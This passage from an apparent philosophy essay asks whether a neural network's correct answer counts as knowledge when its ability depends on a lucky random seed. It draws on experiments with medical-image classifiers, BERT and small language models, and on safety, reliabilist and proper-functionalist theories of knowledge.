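Two of the experiments used medical images. In the first, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. The networks differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected by chance, because there were only 287 photographs from the new camera and 3,712 in the standard test. A statistical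 test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 0.7% of the time. Two of the networks also had similar patterns of confidence on the four familiar camera types but clearly different patterns on the fifth. A hospital that buys a network trained elsewhere is in a similar situation if its camera is of a type absent from the training data.

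The second experiment, with ten networks that classify skin conditions, gives weaker evidence. The researchers checked whether accuracy for patients of a given skin type varied between seeds more than chance would explain. It did not for three of the four skin types they report, with p-values of 0.54, 0.29 and 0.42. For the fourth, with 798 images, the p-value was 0.03. Four such tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about one time in nine, and the researchers call the results exploratory.

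In another experiment, networks that differed only in their random seeds relied on a shortcut to different degrees. The researchers trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version with twenty seeds, producing a hundred networks that score how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they tested whether each network rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking." The sentences don't mention the doctor's sex, so a network that ignored the association between profession and sex would show no preference. Every network's preferences tracked the real share of women in each profession to some extent, with correlations from about 0.3 to 0.7, so an engineer could not have avoided the shortcut by luckily picking one of these networks. On the standard test, all hundred agreed with human ratings about equally well, with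 correlations of 0.87 to 0.90.

### Why the data cannot choose

D'Amour and colleagues also studied models simple enough to show why the training data don't determine the outcome. One forecasts epidemics from two unknown numbers, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, while almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D. The early case counts therefore determine this rate but not β and D individually.

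A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2) and equally one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2). But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. The paper shows that a training run's forecast depends on its starting value of D.

If a run happens to start in the right place, it will find the true pair and forecast the peak correctly. But nothing in the data favored that pair. If the disease had been of the other kind, the early case counts would have been the same, and the run would have made the same forecast and been badly wrong. Much like Dylan's guess about the jack of hearts, the lucky start produced a true answer without producing any ability, so the luck is veritic. The hospital's sound networks are different because each X-ray shows the patient's lungs, and a change in the lungs would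 change the answer. Whether a good start gives a model an ability or only a true answer depends on whether the input contains the information that would settle the question.

The other analysis concerns a simple neural network, the random feature model, and works as follows:

1. The network receives an input **x**, a list of *d* numbers. It multiplies **x** by a table of random numbers **W** with *N* rows and applies a simple function σ to each result. This gives *N* features of the input. The table **W** is fixed from the start and training never changes it, so it plays the part of the seed.
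2. Training adjusts only the weights **θ** that combine the features into an answer, f(**x**) = **θ**ᵀσ(**Wx**). The correct answer is always a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in **x**.
3. If the network has at least as many features as there are training examples, many choices of **θ** fit every example perfectly. Training picks the one whose weights are smallest overall.
4. The researchers then calculate what happens as the number of examples, the number of features and the length of the input all grow without limit in fixed proportions. Any two random tables, **W₁** and **W₂**, lead to networks with the same average error on new inputs from the same source. But the two networks compute functions that are nearly as unlike each other as that shared level of error allows.
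5. For any particular table **W₀**, it is possible to work out a small fixed change **x₀** that, when added to every input, raises the error of the network built on **W₀** as much as threefold. The same change barely affects a network built on a different table.

Every network of this kind therefore has a weak spot, and the random table determines where it is. No table gives a better ability than another, so getting a particular table involves no capacity luck. But the network could have been vulnerable in a different direction, and constitutive luck describes this fairly well.

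It is less clear how much the weak spot matters in practice. The harmful change is one that somebody calculates from **W₀**, and an ordinary change in the inputs would be unlikely to match it. A second hospital could easily put the same marker on all its X-rays without meaning any harm, but it would be very unlikely to produce **x₀** by accident.

### Seeds that divide cleanly

In some experiments the seeds do separate into good and bad. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same or different. They took one model that had already learned from captioned photographs, fine-tuned it on pairs of random squiggles, and tested it on handwritten characters, colored shapes and photographs of objects, none of which had appeared in the fine-tuning.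 With four of five seeds the model scored nearly 100% on all three, but with the fifth it did much worse on all of them.

Results were similarly split for a model of an older design fine-tuned on handwritten characters, with three seeds scoring above 80% and two well below. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the order of the examples. Some orders apparently led the network to compare objects in general, and others to do something narrower.

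Five seeds are too few to show how common bad seeds are, since one failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. No other combination of model and training pictures split this way on all the unfamiliar tests. When the researchers fine-tuned the first model on colored shapes instead, its typical score on squiggles was 50.0%, the same as guessing, so in that case the choice of training pictures mattered far more than the seed.

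A larger experiment gives a cleaner split. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog will sleep" into "Will the dog sleep?" Two rules produce this question. The correct rule for English moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and a cruder one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They differ only on sentences such as "The dog that can swim will sleep," where the correct rule gives "Will the dog that can swim sleep?" and the cruder one gives "Can the dog that swim will sleep?"

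Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The rest of the training text contained sentences whose structure encouraged one rule or the other, and the researchers varied the mixture. For each mixture they trained eighty networks with different seeds. When 90% of these sentences encouraged the correct rule, most six-layer networks scored 100% on the sentences that separate the rules, and some scored 0%. Even when all of them encouraged the correct rule, some networks learned the other rule.

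This is the closest real match for the hospital's X-ray readers, with the two rules in place of the lungs and the marker. The capacity view is right about what the successful networks have, since they apply the correct rule to sentences that the training questions never required them to handle. The networks at 0% apply the wrong rule just as consistently.

Researchers can even see the difference without the test sentences. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a 2025 paper on this task and a similar one with nested brackets, examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on. Networks with a head that tracked the nested structure of inputs like those in training were more likely to follow the structural rule on unfamiliar inputs. Sosa requires a competence to have a basis in the one who has it, and here researchers can point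 to part of that basis.

### Newer and larger models

BERT and ResNet-50 are small by current standards, and the effect of the seed might disappear as models grow. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a large set of language models built to test this. It has ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed determined both the starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

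Scores on multiple-choice tests were steady across seeds. Only two of the fifty runs stood out from others of the same size, and both had sudden jumps in training error. Individual answers were much less steady. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means agreement on about 62% of questions.

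These figures do not show that the seeds led to different features. Models this small often guess, and on the hardest tests they did no better than chance, so much of the disagreement could be noise. Van der Wal and colleagues' models similarly varied a good deal in gender bias, but they suspect that the bias tests are unreliable and that the models differ less than the results suggest. The same doubt could apply to the experiment with doctors who walk, although the networks there clearly differed despite having nearly identical scores.

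Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked more closely at the same models. At each point in a text, they compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds gave to every possible next word, which can differ even when the models would choose the same word. For about the first 16 training steps, little changed. By step 256 the models had become very similar, because they had all learned how common each word is and not much else. Between steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context, they moved sharply apart. After that the larger models slowly grew alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

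The models' error fell throughout, even while they were becoming less alike. Their growing similarity at the end was uneven. Words like "the" and "of" gave similar results with every seed, but nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more, and on rare words the models finished further apart than they were before training. This evidence suggests that size helps, but mostly with what is common in the training text, while the questions on which a lucky seed would matter are more likely to involve what is rare.

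Zhao and colleagues found that size can have opposite effects on different tasks. Training a large model from scratch eighty times would have been too expensive, so they took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and continued the training. The new training text was mostly news, with some multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the text, some of the eighty smaller models scored near 0% because they did not produce valid answers, and the rest scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing. All eighty larger models scored about 25% or more, as did all eighty smaller models when the questions made up over 20% of the text.

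In the question-forming task, the seed mattered more in larger networks. Networks with three layers clustered around 70% on the sentences that separate the two rules, because they followed neither rule consistently. Networks with six layers could learn a rule properly, so their scores split between 100% and 0% depending on which rule they learned.

A third task, adding long numbers, suggests how the two effects fit together. The researchers trained networks from 200 seeds at each size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. The smallest networks all failed the test. Above a certain size, some seeds suddenly succeeded, and the share that did rose gradually as the networks grew. A network needs enough capacity before any seed can be lucky, and luck becomes less necessary as capacity increases further.

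The most recent evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a model with about two billion weights on 460 hours of recorded speech, once with each of six seeds. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six word error rates (roughly, the percentage of words the model gets wrong) differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The seed with the lowest error rate on the first set of recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

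Every run started from identical weights, so the seed could only change the order of the recordings and the dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network during training). When the researchers turned dropout off, at least 78% of the variation remained on each measure they checked, so the order was probably the main cause. The seed had a large effect on error rates for some groups of speakers. For Black speakers, for whom the model made the most errors, the error rate differed by 4.68 points between the best and worst seeds.

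With a model of eight billion weights, the spread across three seeds was smaller, at 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice, though three seeds would tend to show a smaller range than six anyway. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech also reduced the effect of the seed without removing it. But the variation grew when the researchers went from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, and again when they went through the 460 hours three times instead of once.

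McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that scores were steady across seeds on familiar data but scattered elsewhere, and in 2026 the same contrast was still present in models many times the size of BERT. The leading models of 2026 are far larger still, and the cost of training one many times over makes it hard to find out whether they show it too.

### All sound, split or spread

The results fall into three patterns. In the first, every seed gives a network the ability in question. The larger Qwen model comes nearest to this, although all eighty copies learned mostly how to answer in the right format. Such a network is hardly lucky to have its ability, because another seed would have given it the same one. The capacity view is then correct, but there is hardly any luck to excuse. The argument that another seed might have led to a wrong answer also loses its force, and there is no constitutive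 luck on Levy's account, because a trait that practically every sibling shares is too common to count as lucky.

In the second pattern, the networks split into two groups, as in the question-forming and squiggle experiments. The capacity view is strongest here, because the lucky networks can do something the others cannot. But the argument from other seeds is also strongest here, since a different seed could have reversed a network's answer to every sentence on which the rules disagree. How much this threatens the lucky network's answers depends partly on the share of seeds that are sound. Constitutive luck describes both groups equally well, because each network has a definite and lasting disposition partly because of its seed.

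In the third pattern, performance varies across seeds and even the best network is partly unreliable. This was the result for BERT on misleading sentences, for ResNet-50 on damaged photographs and for the association between professions and gender. It undermines the second step of the capacity argument, which says that the lucky network has a reliable ability after training. Suppose the best of a hundred copies of BERT correctly answers that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." It still doesn't know this, because it gets about a third of such pairs wrong and its answer could easily have been false. That risk comes from how this copy processes sentences, not from how the other copies perform.

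A defender of the capacity view can say that a network has a narrower ability than its engineers hoped, limited to the inputs it handles well. The idea of constitutive luck applies without such an adjustment, because a tendency to rely on a shortcut can be stronger or weaker, just as a person can be more or less timid. But because this tendency comes in degrees, the idea doesn't help us decide which of these networks know anything.

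The spread is the most common of the three in these experiments. The clean splits come mainly from tasks that researchers designed so that exactly two rules fit the training data, like the hospital case with its thirty sound networks and seventy shortcut networks. Engineers who covered the markers on real X-rays might well find that all hundred networks depended on them to some extent, with scores anywhere from 60% to 90%. They would then have to decide how much a network can rely on a marker and still count as reading the lungs.

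## Which possible errors count against the network

The hospital example is simpler than most real cases, but it is useful for examining a disagreement that further experiments could not settle. Defenders of the capacity and veritic views both consider whether a correct answer could easily have been false, but they differ over what to hold fixed. Defenders of the capacity view hold the finished network fixed and vary the patient's circumstances. A defender of the veritic view who counts the seed against the answer holds only the training procedure fixed and varies the seed as well.

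### Changing the patient or changing the seed

The woman with the broken hip has clear patches on her lungs but a misleading marker, and every sound network classifies her X-ray correctly. Suppose the hospital has a sound network. It would still have answered "pneumonia" if she had been positioned a few centimeters to the left, taken a shallower breath, or had the X-ray a day earlier, when the patches were slightly smaller.

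If the woman stays the same and only the seed changes, seventy of the hundred networks classify her as not having pneumonia. On this test, the hospital's correct answer could very easily have been wrong.

The second test depends on a detail in the definition of safety. The woman has pneumonia whatever the seed is, and the seed affects only whether the network reaches that diagnosis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines both strong and weak safety in terms of worlds where the person holds the same belief. By those definitions, a change of seed alone can never make the diagnosis unsafe. The thirty networks that give it are right, and the other seventy don't count because they give a different answer.

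The argument from other seeds therefore depends on Pritchard's broader rule, under which any false belief formed in the same way counts. Pritchard adopted this rule for a good reason, to deal with people who do arithmetic by tossing coins. But it supports the argument only if a shortcut network forms its answer in the same way as a sound one, which defenders of the capacity view deny.

Pritchard also discusses an older condition, sensitivity, which requires that the person would not have believed something if it had been false. In the closest world in which the woman is healthy, the engineers need not have chosen a different seed, so the hospital has the same sound network, which correctly reports clear lungs. Sensitivity thus supports the capacity view, but the support is doubtful because the condition excludes some ordinary knowledge. Someone who has seen a colleague's socks all day knows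 that the colleague is still wearing them on the train home, but would still believe this if a thief had stolen them.

### An error rate is not the safety of an answer

Suppose a new hospital buys a network from the first one. Its patients are similar, but its technicians use the markers differently, so that the marker agrees with the diagnosis only half the time. A sound network still gets 5% of the images wrong, while a shortcut network gets 50% wrong. For a sibling network drawn at random from the hundred, the chance of an error is

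0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 50% = 1.5% + 35% = 36.5%.

If all hundred networks read 1,000 of the new hospital's X-rays, the 30 sound networks would make 1,500 errors and the 70 shortcut networks would make 35,000, out of 100,000 answers in total. On the original test, both kinds of network have a 5% error rate, so the rate is the same whether the engineers keep their network or draw another.

No network in the example has an error rate of 36.5%, because each gets either 5% or 50% of the new hospital's images wrong. The figure describes the risk that the engineers take when they draw a seed, averaged over networks and patients. Safety concerns one answer, and an average can be the same for answers that differ greatly in how easily they could have been wrong. This is already true of the original test. If the two kinds of network miss entirely different images there, the errors are distributed like this:

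| Images in the original test | Networks out of 100 that get each image wrong |
|---|---|
| 900 that both kinds read correctly | 0 |
| 50 on which only the marker misleads | 70 |
| 50 on which only the lungs mislead | 30 |

In total, 5,000 of the 100,000 answers are wrong, or 5%. But a change of seed would probably lead to the wrong answer for the woman with the broken hip, though it would be harmless for a typical patient.

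The error rate of a fixed network does not measure safety either. Suppose a second patient has pneumonia with patches so faint that the sound network only just detects them. If he had breathed in a little less deeply, it would have missed them. The same network, with the same 5% error rate, reads both his X-ray and the woman's, but only her diagnosis is safe.

Vandenburgh suggests connecting probability with closeness by treating the actual patient as a random draw from the hospital's patients and counting a possibility as near if it is probable enough given the model's answer. On this approach, errors that somebody would have to engineer usually do not count against the network. An attacker can make some image classifiers change their answer by altering a single pixel, but this threatens knowledge only where such attacks are likely. Similarly, somebody could disguise mules as zebras, but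 visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras.

A bad seed requires no attacker, and its probability was 70% when the engineers typed the number, so it is not far-fetched in this way. But once training is over, the probability that this network relies on the marker is zero, even if the engineers do not know that. We therefore still have to decide whether the approach should use the probability before or after training.

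Timing matters on other accounts too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* lists time among the factors that affect which worlds are close. Levy's definition of chancy luck, quoted in *On luck and modality*, is more specific, because it considers only worlds that a small change just before the event could bring about. A small change just before the end of training, or at least before training began, could have given the hospital a shortcut network, but a small change just before the woman's X-ray could not. By this definition, it may be a matter of chance that the network is sound but not that it reads her X-ray correctly.

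### One answer, many kinds of process

The dispute resembles the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against reliabilist theories of justification in 1998. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, explains that a particular process happens only once, so only a type of process can be reliable, and every process belongs to many types. Suppose Jones reads in the local newspaper that he has won the lottery. Reading the local newspaper is probably a reliable way to form beliefs, but reading in general probably is not.

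A type is too narrow if its only member is Jones's forming this belief on this occasion, because it is then perfectly reliable whenever the belief is true. A type that includes both careful and careless reading is too broad, because it makes beliefs of very different quality count as equally good. Conee and Feldman also require that the type be chosen on principle, not case by case, and that the results fit reasonable judgments about which beliefs are justified.

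The sound network's answer about the woman also belongs to many types. One is reading X-rays with clear patches using these weights, which hardly ever goes wrong. Another is reading any chest X-ray using these weights, which goes wrong 5% of the time at the new hospital. A third is using whatever network the training procedure produces, which goes wrong there 36.5% of the time.

Theories of luck have the same problem, which *On luck and modality* compares to the reference-class problem in statistics. A person may have a low chance of catching a disease as a member of the whole population and a high chance as a member of the group exposed to it. Likewise, an account of luck in terms of possible worlds has to specify which initial conditions stay the same in those worlds, and different choices lead to different verdicts.

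*On luck and modality* discusses a story of Lackey's in which Sophie buries treasure at the one spot on the northwest corner of an island where roses will grow. Vincent, who knows nothing of this, goes to plant a rose bush in the same corner and digs up the treasure. Lackey thinks this is plainly lucky, although it could hardly have turned out otherwise. Pritchard replies that small changes, such as Sophie burying the treasure deeper, would have led Vincent to miss it, and that if we rule out all such changes, he was bound to find it and was not lucky. The paper concludes that someone could know everything that happens in every possible world and still be unable to tell whether Vincent was lucky, because none of those facts determine what to hold fixed.

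Like the depth of the hole, the seed can be held fixed or allowed to vary. If we hold it fixed, the network was bound to read the woman's X-ray correctly, but if we let it vary, the network would probably have misread it. Pritchard recommends holding fixed the salient features of an event, provided that they do not guarantee it. But an engineer and a patient may find different features salient.

### Algorithms and parameters

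Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, offers a principled way to choose. He classifies a process by its algorithm, the steps that lead from input to output, and by the values of its parameters, the general psychological variables that affect processing. Someone who multiplies by looking up a table uses a different algorithm from someone who multiplies by repeated addition. If two people recognize objects by the same algorithm but one is drunk, their parameter values differ. Lyons developed this scheme for reliabilists, but he notes that other theories rely on similar ideas of a "method", and he would be glad if the scheme served them too.

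He counts a variable as a parameter only if there are psychological laws about its effects, so that not every difference creates a new process. So seeing a cat and seeing a dog are not separate processes just because the animals differ. Lighting can count as a parameter because it affects what a viewer can make out across a wide range of objects.

Some of Lyons's own examples suggest that trained weights are parameters. The visual system judges depth by weighting and combining several cues, such as the difference between the images in the two eyes, and Lyons counts that weighting as a parameter. A network that relies heavily on the lungs and hardly at all on the marker weights its cues differently from one that does the reverse. Lyons also counts as a parameter how sharply a person's mental template for a bird distinguishes it from similar birds. Training adjusts roughly the same thing when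 it makes a network respond to cloudy patches.

The requirement of a law is hard to meet for individual weights, since nobody has a law about the effect of, say, the four-millionth weight in an X-ray classifier. A better candidate is how much a network relies on the lungs and how much on the marker. This balance has a general effect, because networks that rely on the marker will fail wherever it misleads. It would put the thirty sound networks in one type and the seventy shortcut networks in another. Someone might instead treat the individual weights as part of the algorithm, since they are numbers in the steps the network uses to calculate its answer, and there would then be a hundred types. Either way, a sound network and a shortcut network use different processes, and the sound network's process includes its mistakes about faint patches as well as its successes.

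Including the mistakes matters because a type can be made trivially reliable by narrowing it. James Beebe proposed that we keep dividing a type by every factor that changes the probability of a true belief. Dutant and Olsson proved that this rule either gives no determinate result or makes reliability collapse into truth. In the hospital case, the rule would separate images with clear patches from images with faint ones, and continue until one group contained only correct answers. Fixing the weights narrows the type far less than that.

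Lyons judges a process by its errors as well as its successes. If someone "multiplies" numbers by adding them, Lyons denies that their belief that 2 × 2 = 4 is justified, because the same process gives wrong answers for nearly every other pair. Similarly, a shortcut network's correct answer about a chest-ward patient comes from the same process as its wrong answer about the woman with the broken hip. Whether that process is reliable also depends on where the network is used, and Lyons leaves the choice of environment as a separate problem.

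Lyons also sets aside how far back in time a process extends, and whether an acquired process must have come from a reliable way of acquiring processes. A defender of the veritic view can therefore accept everything he says about weights and insist that training is the early part of the process that produced the diagnosis. Once we decide that the process starts with the X-ray, we can use Lyons's proposal to determine which answers belong together. The proposal gives some support to that starting point, since training seems to be how the network got its parameter values, but it does not establish it.

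### The case for counting the whole procedure

One reason to include training in the description of the process is that the engineers can specify the training procedure before they know how it will turn out. They can say they will train a network on these X-rays with a random seed and keep it if it scores well, but they don't yet know whether it will read the lungs. Describing the process by the network's weights only after finding that they are good may look like choosing the description to get the desired verdict.

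*Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a 2026 paper, raises this issue for language models, which are much more complicated systems. It points out that a model's answer depends on its initial training, further training on human ratings, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its instructions, so the process can be described in many ways. It allows that a reliabilist could describe the process as answering from retrieved records with specified tools and checks, but holds that the description has to be settled beforehand. A hospital could apply this advice by specifying how it tests and selects networks. If it specifies only the score, the resulting process type includes all hundred networks.

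Fixing the weights can also meet this demand, though. Before training, the engineers can decide to judge each answer by the record of whichever weights produced it, good or bad, even though they will not know that record until they test the network. The accusation of cherry-picking applies only to someone who judges lucky networks by their weights and the others by the training procedure.

Lyons reports that people usually classify processes in general terms, such as seeing, hearing or remembering, which favors the broader type. Olsson proposes an experiment in which one group would watch scenes of people forming beliefs and judge whether the beliefs were justified, while another group judged whether the people had formed them reliably. If both groups watched a doctor read a diagnosis on a screen, the second would probably describe her as trusting the hospital's program, and few would mention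 its weights. The experiment might then show that people treat all hundred networks alike, but it would measure only how they judge the doctor's belief, not how the network reached its answer.

Counting the whole procedure does make sense for the doctor, because she would form her belief in the same way whichever network the engineers had installed. If she knows how they chose the network, 36.5% is the right estimate of her risk of error at the new hospital.

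Including the training procedure when we judge the network's own answer seems to count a danger that had already passed. In *Knowledge Under Threat*, Bogardus finds this fallacy in three earlier objections to safety, which infer that a belief was unsafe from the risk the person faced just before forming it. He then gives his own example of unsafe knowledge. Smith reads the time from the world's most accurate clock, which could easily have stopped. Fernando Broncano-Berrocal replies in *Is Safety In Danger?* (2014) that such cases only confirm that safety depends on the method. If reading a working clock is a different method from reading a broken one, Smith's belief is safe.

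One objection to that reply is that if every breakdown creates a new method, no method can ever break down. The objection is weaker against holding a network's weights fixed. A shortcut network has different weights from a sound one from the start of its use, so it is not a sound network that has stopped working, and a sound network keeps the same weights when it makes a mistake.

### How many bad seeds are too many

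Someone who includes the training procedure still has to decide how many failures to tolerate. In 2003, Pritchard's threshold for veritic luck was that the belief would be false in nearly all nearby worlds. In 2005 he lowered it to at least half of them, and his later version of safety allows no errors in the very closest worlds. The table applies these thresholds to the woman's diagnosis, treating each seed as one nearby world and assuming the hospital has a sound network.

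| Networks out of 100 that get her wrong | Lucky by the 2003 definition? | Lucky by the 2005 definition? | Safe by the later version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | Yes |
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 70 | No | Yes | No |
| 99 | Yes | Yes | No |

In the original example, seventy networks misdiagnose her. That is a clear majority but not nearly all, so the 2003 definition would not count her diagnosis as veritically lucky even if we included the choice of seed.

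The strict version has the opposite problem. Any other seed could have been chosen just as easily by typing a different number, so even one bad seed in a million makes the diagnosis unsafe, just as a losing lottery ticket could easily have won. Hardly any training procedure could guarantee that no seed would yield a network that misread this patient, and few medical schools could guarantee that none of their graduates would misread the patient. If we fix the weights instead, the strict version counts the woman's diagnosis as safe and that of the man with faint patches as unsafe, which seems right.

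A threshold of one half handles high-stakes cases badly. In *On luck and modality*, Samuel survives a game of Russian roulette. He would survive in five of the six nearby cases, so the threshold does not count him as lucky, though he surely is. Levy's remedy is to require fewer failures when more is at stake, but E. J. Coffman objects that nearly every important event involving any chance would then be lucky. On Levy's rule, a network that diagnoses pneumonia might be sound by luck while an equally sound network that sorts holiday photographs was not, even if the same share of seeds had produced sound networks in both cases. It is sensible to test a network more carefully when more is at stake, but odd to make what it knows depend on the stakes.

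Counting worlds also raises a mathematical problem. For each seed, there are infinitely many possible worlds that differ only trivially, such as in where a doctor parked that morning. There are therefore infinitely many worlds with a sound network and infinitely many with a shortcut network, so we cannot compare them by number alone. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson use density instead of a count, in the sense that perfect squares become less dense as numbers get larger, and give less weight to more distant worlds. The hospital can avoid the problem by counting its hundred seeds, but the result is then a probability, which Pritchard wanted to keep separate from closeness.

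If we include the choice of seed, whether the woman's diagnosis is safe also depends on which seeds were available. Suppose the engineers pick seed 12, which produces a sound network, from a menu of a hundred. If a software update had already shortened the menu to twenty seeds, all of them good, the same pick would have given them identical weights. Yet the diagnosis would count as unsafe with the longer menu and safe with the shorter one. As with the laboratory that drew 42 from a bag, the length of the menu changes the engineers' risk of picking a bad seed without changing how the network reads her X-ray.

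## Whether an ability acquired by accident gives knowledge

If we hold the finished network fixed and vary only the patients, a sound network does well, and its answer about the woman with the broken hip could not easily have been wrong. Someone might still object to how it acquired its ability. The engineers typed in a seed without knowing what network it would produce, and people sometimes deny that a believer has knowledge because of how she came by her method, even if the method never fails.

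Broncano-Berrocal's *Is Lucky Belief Justified?* discusses an example of Greco's in which a student picks the correct algorithm for a mathematics test problem on a whim. She has no idea that it is correct and could just as easily have picked a wrong one. The algorithm always gives the right answer, but it seems wrong to say that she knows the answer to the problem.

Greco's explanation is that the algorithm is reliable but the student is not. An ability has to be stable across close possible worlds, and in some of those worlds she picks a wrong algorithm. The engineers chose their seed on a similar whim, but the network then uses the same weights for every X-ray, whereas the student has to choose again for the next problem and may well choose badly. A closer match to the network would be a girl who picks a long-division method on a whim at eight and uses it for the rest of her life. If the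 method is correct, few people would deny that at forty she knows what 156 divided by 12 is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives a reason to doubt that an ability has to last to give knowledge. Someone who acquires a reliable method, uses it successfully and soon loses it to a stroke still seems to have known what she worked out with it. If that is right, the whim itself counts against the student, and the engineers' whim may count against the network.

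### Acquiring a method reliably

Rabinowitz's *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (2005) explains that Goldman separates basic mental processes, such as perception, from methods, which are the algorithms and techniques that people learn. People acquire methods through second-order processes. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman holds that a belief that comes from using a method is fully justified only if a reliable second-order process supplied the method. The careless student fails this condition, because picking algorithms on a whim is not a reliable way to acquire them.

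The network acquired its method of reading lungs through training, a second-order process. Whether training counts as reliable depends on the standard, and Goldman considered several without choosing one. The simplest, which Rabinowitz adopts, is that the methods a second-order process supplies should produce more true beliefs than false ones. The table applies this standard to the hundred networks at three hospitals, assuming that sound networks are right 95% of the time at each hospital.

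| Where the networks work | Sound networks' correct answers | Shortcut networks' correct answers | Correct answers from all hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first hospital | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| A hospital where the marker agrees with the diagnosis half the time | 95% | 50% | 63.5% |
| A hospital with the marker on every X-ray, where one patient in ten has pneumonia | 95% | 10% | 35.5% |

By this standard, training is a reliable way to acquire methods for use at the first two hospitals but not at the last. If the standard instead required most of the methods to be sound, training would not meet it at any hospital, because only 30% are sound.

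Hatfield (1986), in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, doubted that anyone could rate a general learning process in this way. He compared a human learner to a general-purpose machine, whose success depends on its programming, and argued that culture supplies most of that programming. The comparison suits networks well, since the same training program with the same seeds might have produced a hundred sound networks if the hospital's technicians had never put markers on the images. Engineers can rate the program only together with a collection of X-rays and a place of use.

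Someone can be bad at choosing methods but good at forming beliefs with the method she has, and Broncano-Berrocal thinks it would be wrong to call her beliefs unjustified for that reason. If he is right, Goldman's condition is too strict. The hospital's engineers are in a similar position, since they get a sound network 30% of the time but the one they got is right 95% of the time. Broncano-Berrocal does count the math student's belief as unjustified, because she was lucky to use a reliable method. He reconciles the two verdicts by following Greco and requiring a stable ability instead of a good record of choosing. A finished network is stable, so it meets that requirement unless we count the worlds in which the engineers typed another seed.

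Broncano-Berrocal also describes a case in which chance gives someone an ability, rather than sparing one as in the story of the bullet that just missed. God tosses a coin to decide whether Adam will have eyes. Adam gets them, opens them, and comes to know that there are apple trees all around him. Broncano-Berrocal concludes that being lucky to have an ability does not always make it lucky that one exercises it successfully. This is good evidence for the capacity view, but the case differs from a random seed in one respect. The coin settled only whether Adam would have eyes, and God presumably already knew how to make eyes that work, whereas nobody had worked out the weights for reading lungs before the seed and the training produced them.

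### A lesion that is always right

Some philosophers think that reservation decides the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* recounts Alvin Plantinga's best-known example, in which a man named Sam has a brain lesion. Most of the beliefs the lesion causes are false, but it also makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. The process that produces this belief never goes wrong, since only people with the lesion have it. Yet nobody would say that Sam knows he has a lesion.

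Plantinga designed the case to separate a belief's reliability from the health of the mind that forms it. In an older example, a forest ranger who is going deaf hallucinates the sound of his wind chimes and concludes that the wind is blowing. The wind is blowing and the chimes are ringing, but he cannot hear them. He doesn't know that the wind is blowing, and one could explain this by the lack of any reliable link between his hallucinations and the wind. Sam's belief is reliably linked to the truth, so Plantinga infers that something else is missing. He proposes that Sam lacks knowledge because his mind is not working as it should.

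Proper functionalism is the view that a belief can be knowledge only if it comes from mental faculties that are working properly. A thing's design plan specifies how it is supposed to work in various circumstances, in the sense in which a doctor says that a heart is supposed to beat about seventy times a minute. The plan need not come from a designer. Plantinga thinks that God supplied ours, while Ruth Millikan and Peter Graham explain it by evolution. In outline, Plantinga holds that a true belief is knowledge if and only if it meets four conditions:

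1. The faculties that produce it are working properly.
2. Their purpose is to produce true beliefs.
3. The design plan is a good one, so that beliefs formed according to it in the right environment are very likely to be true.
4. The believer is in the kind of environment that the faculties were designed for.

The second condition excludes faculties that do their job well but whose job is not finding the truth. Boyce and Moon, in *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism*, give the example of a parent who is sure that someone fouled his daughter in a basketball game, although nobody could see the play clearly. There was a foul, and the parent's bias was working as it normally does in parents, but he did not know there had been one.

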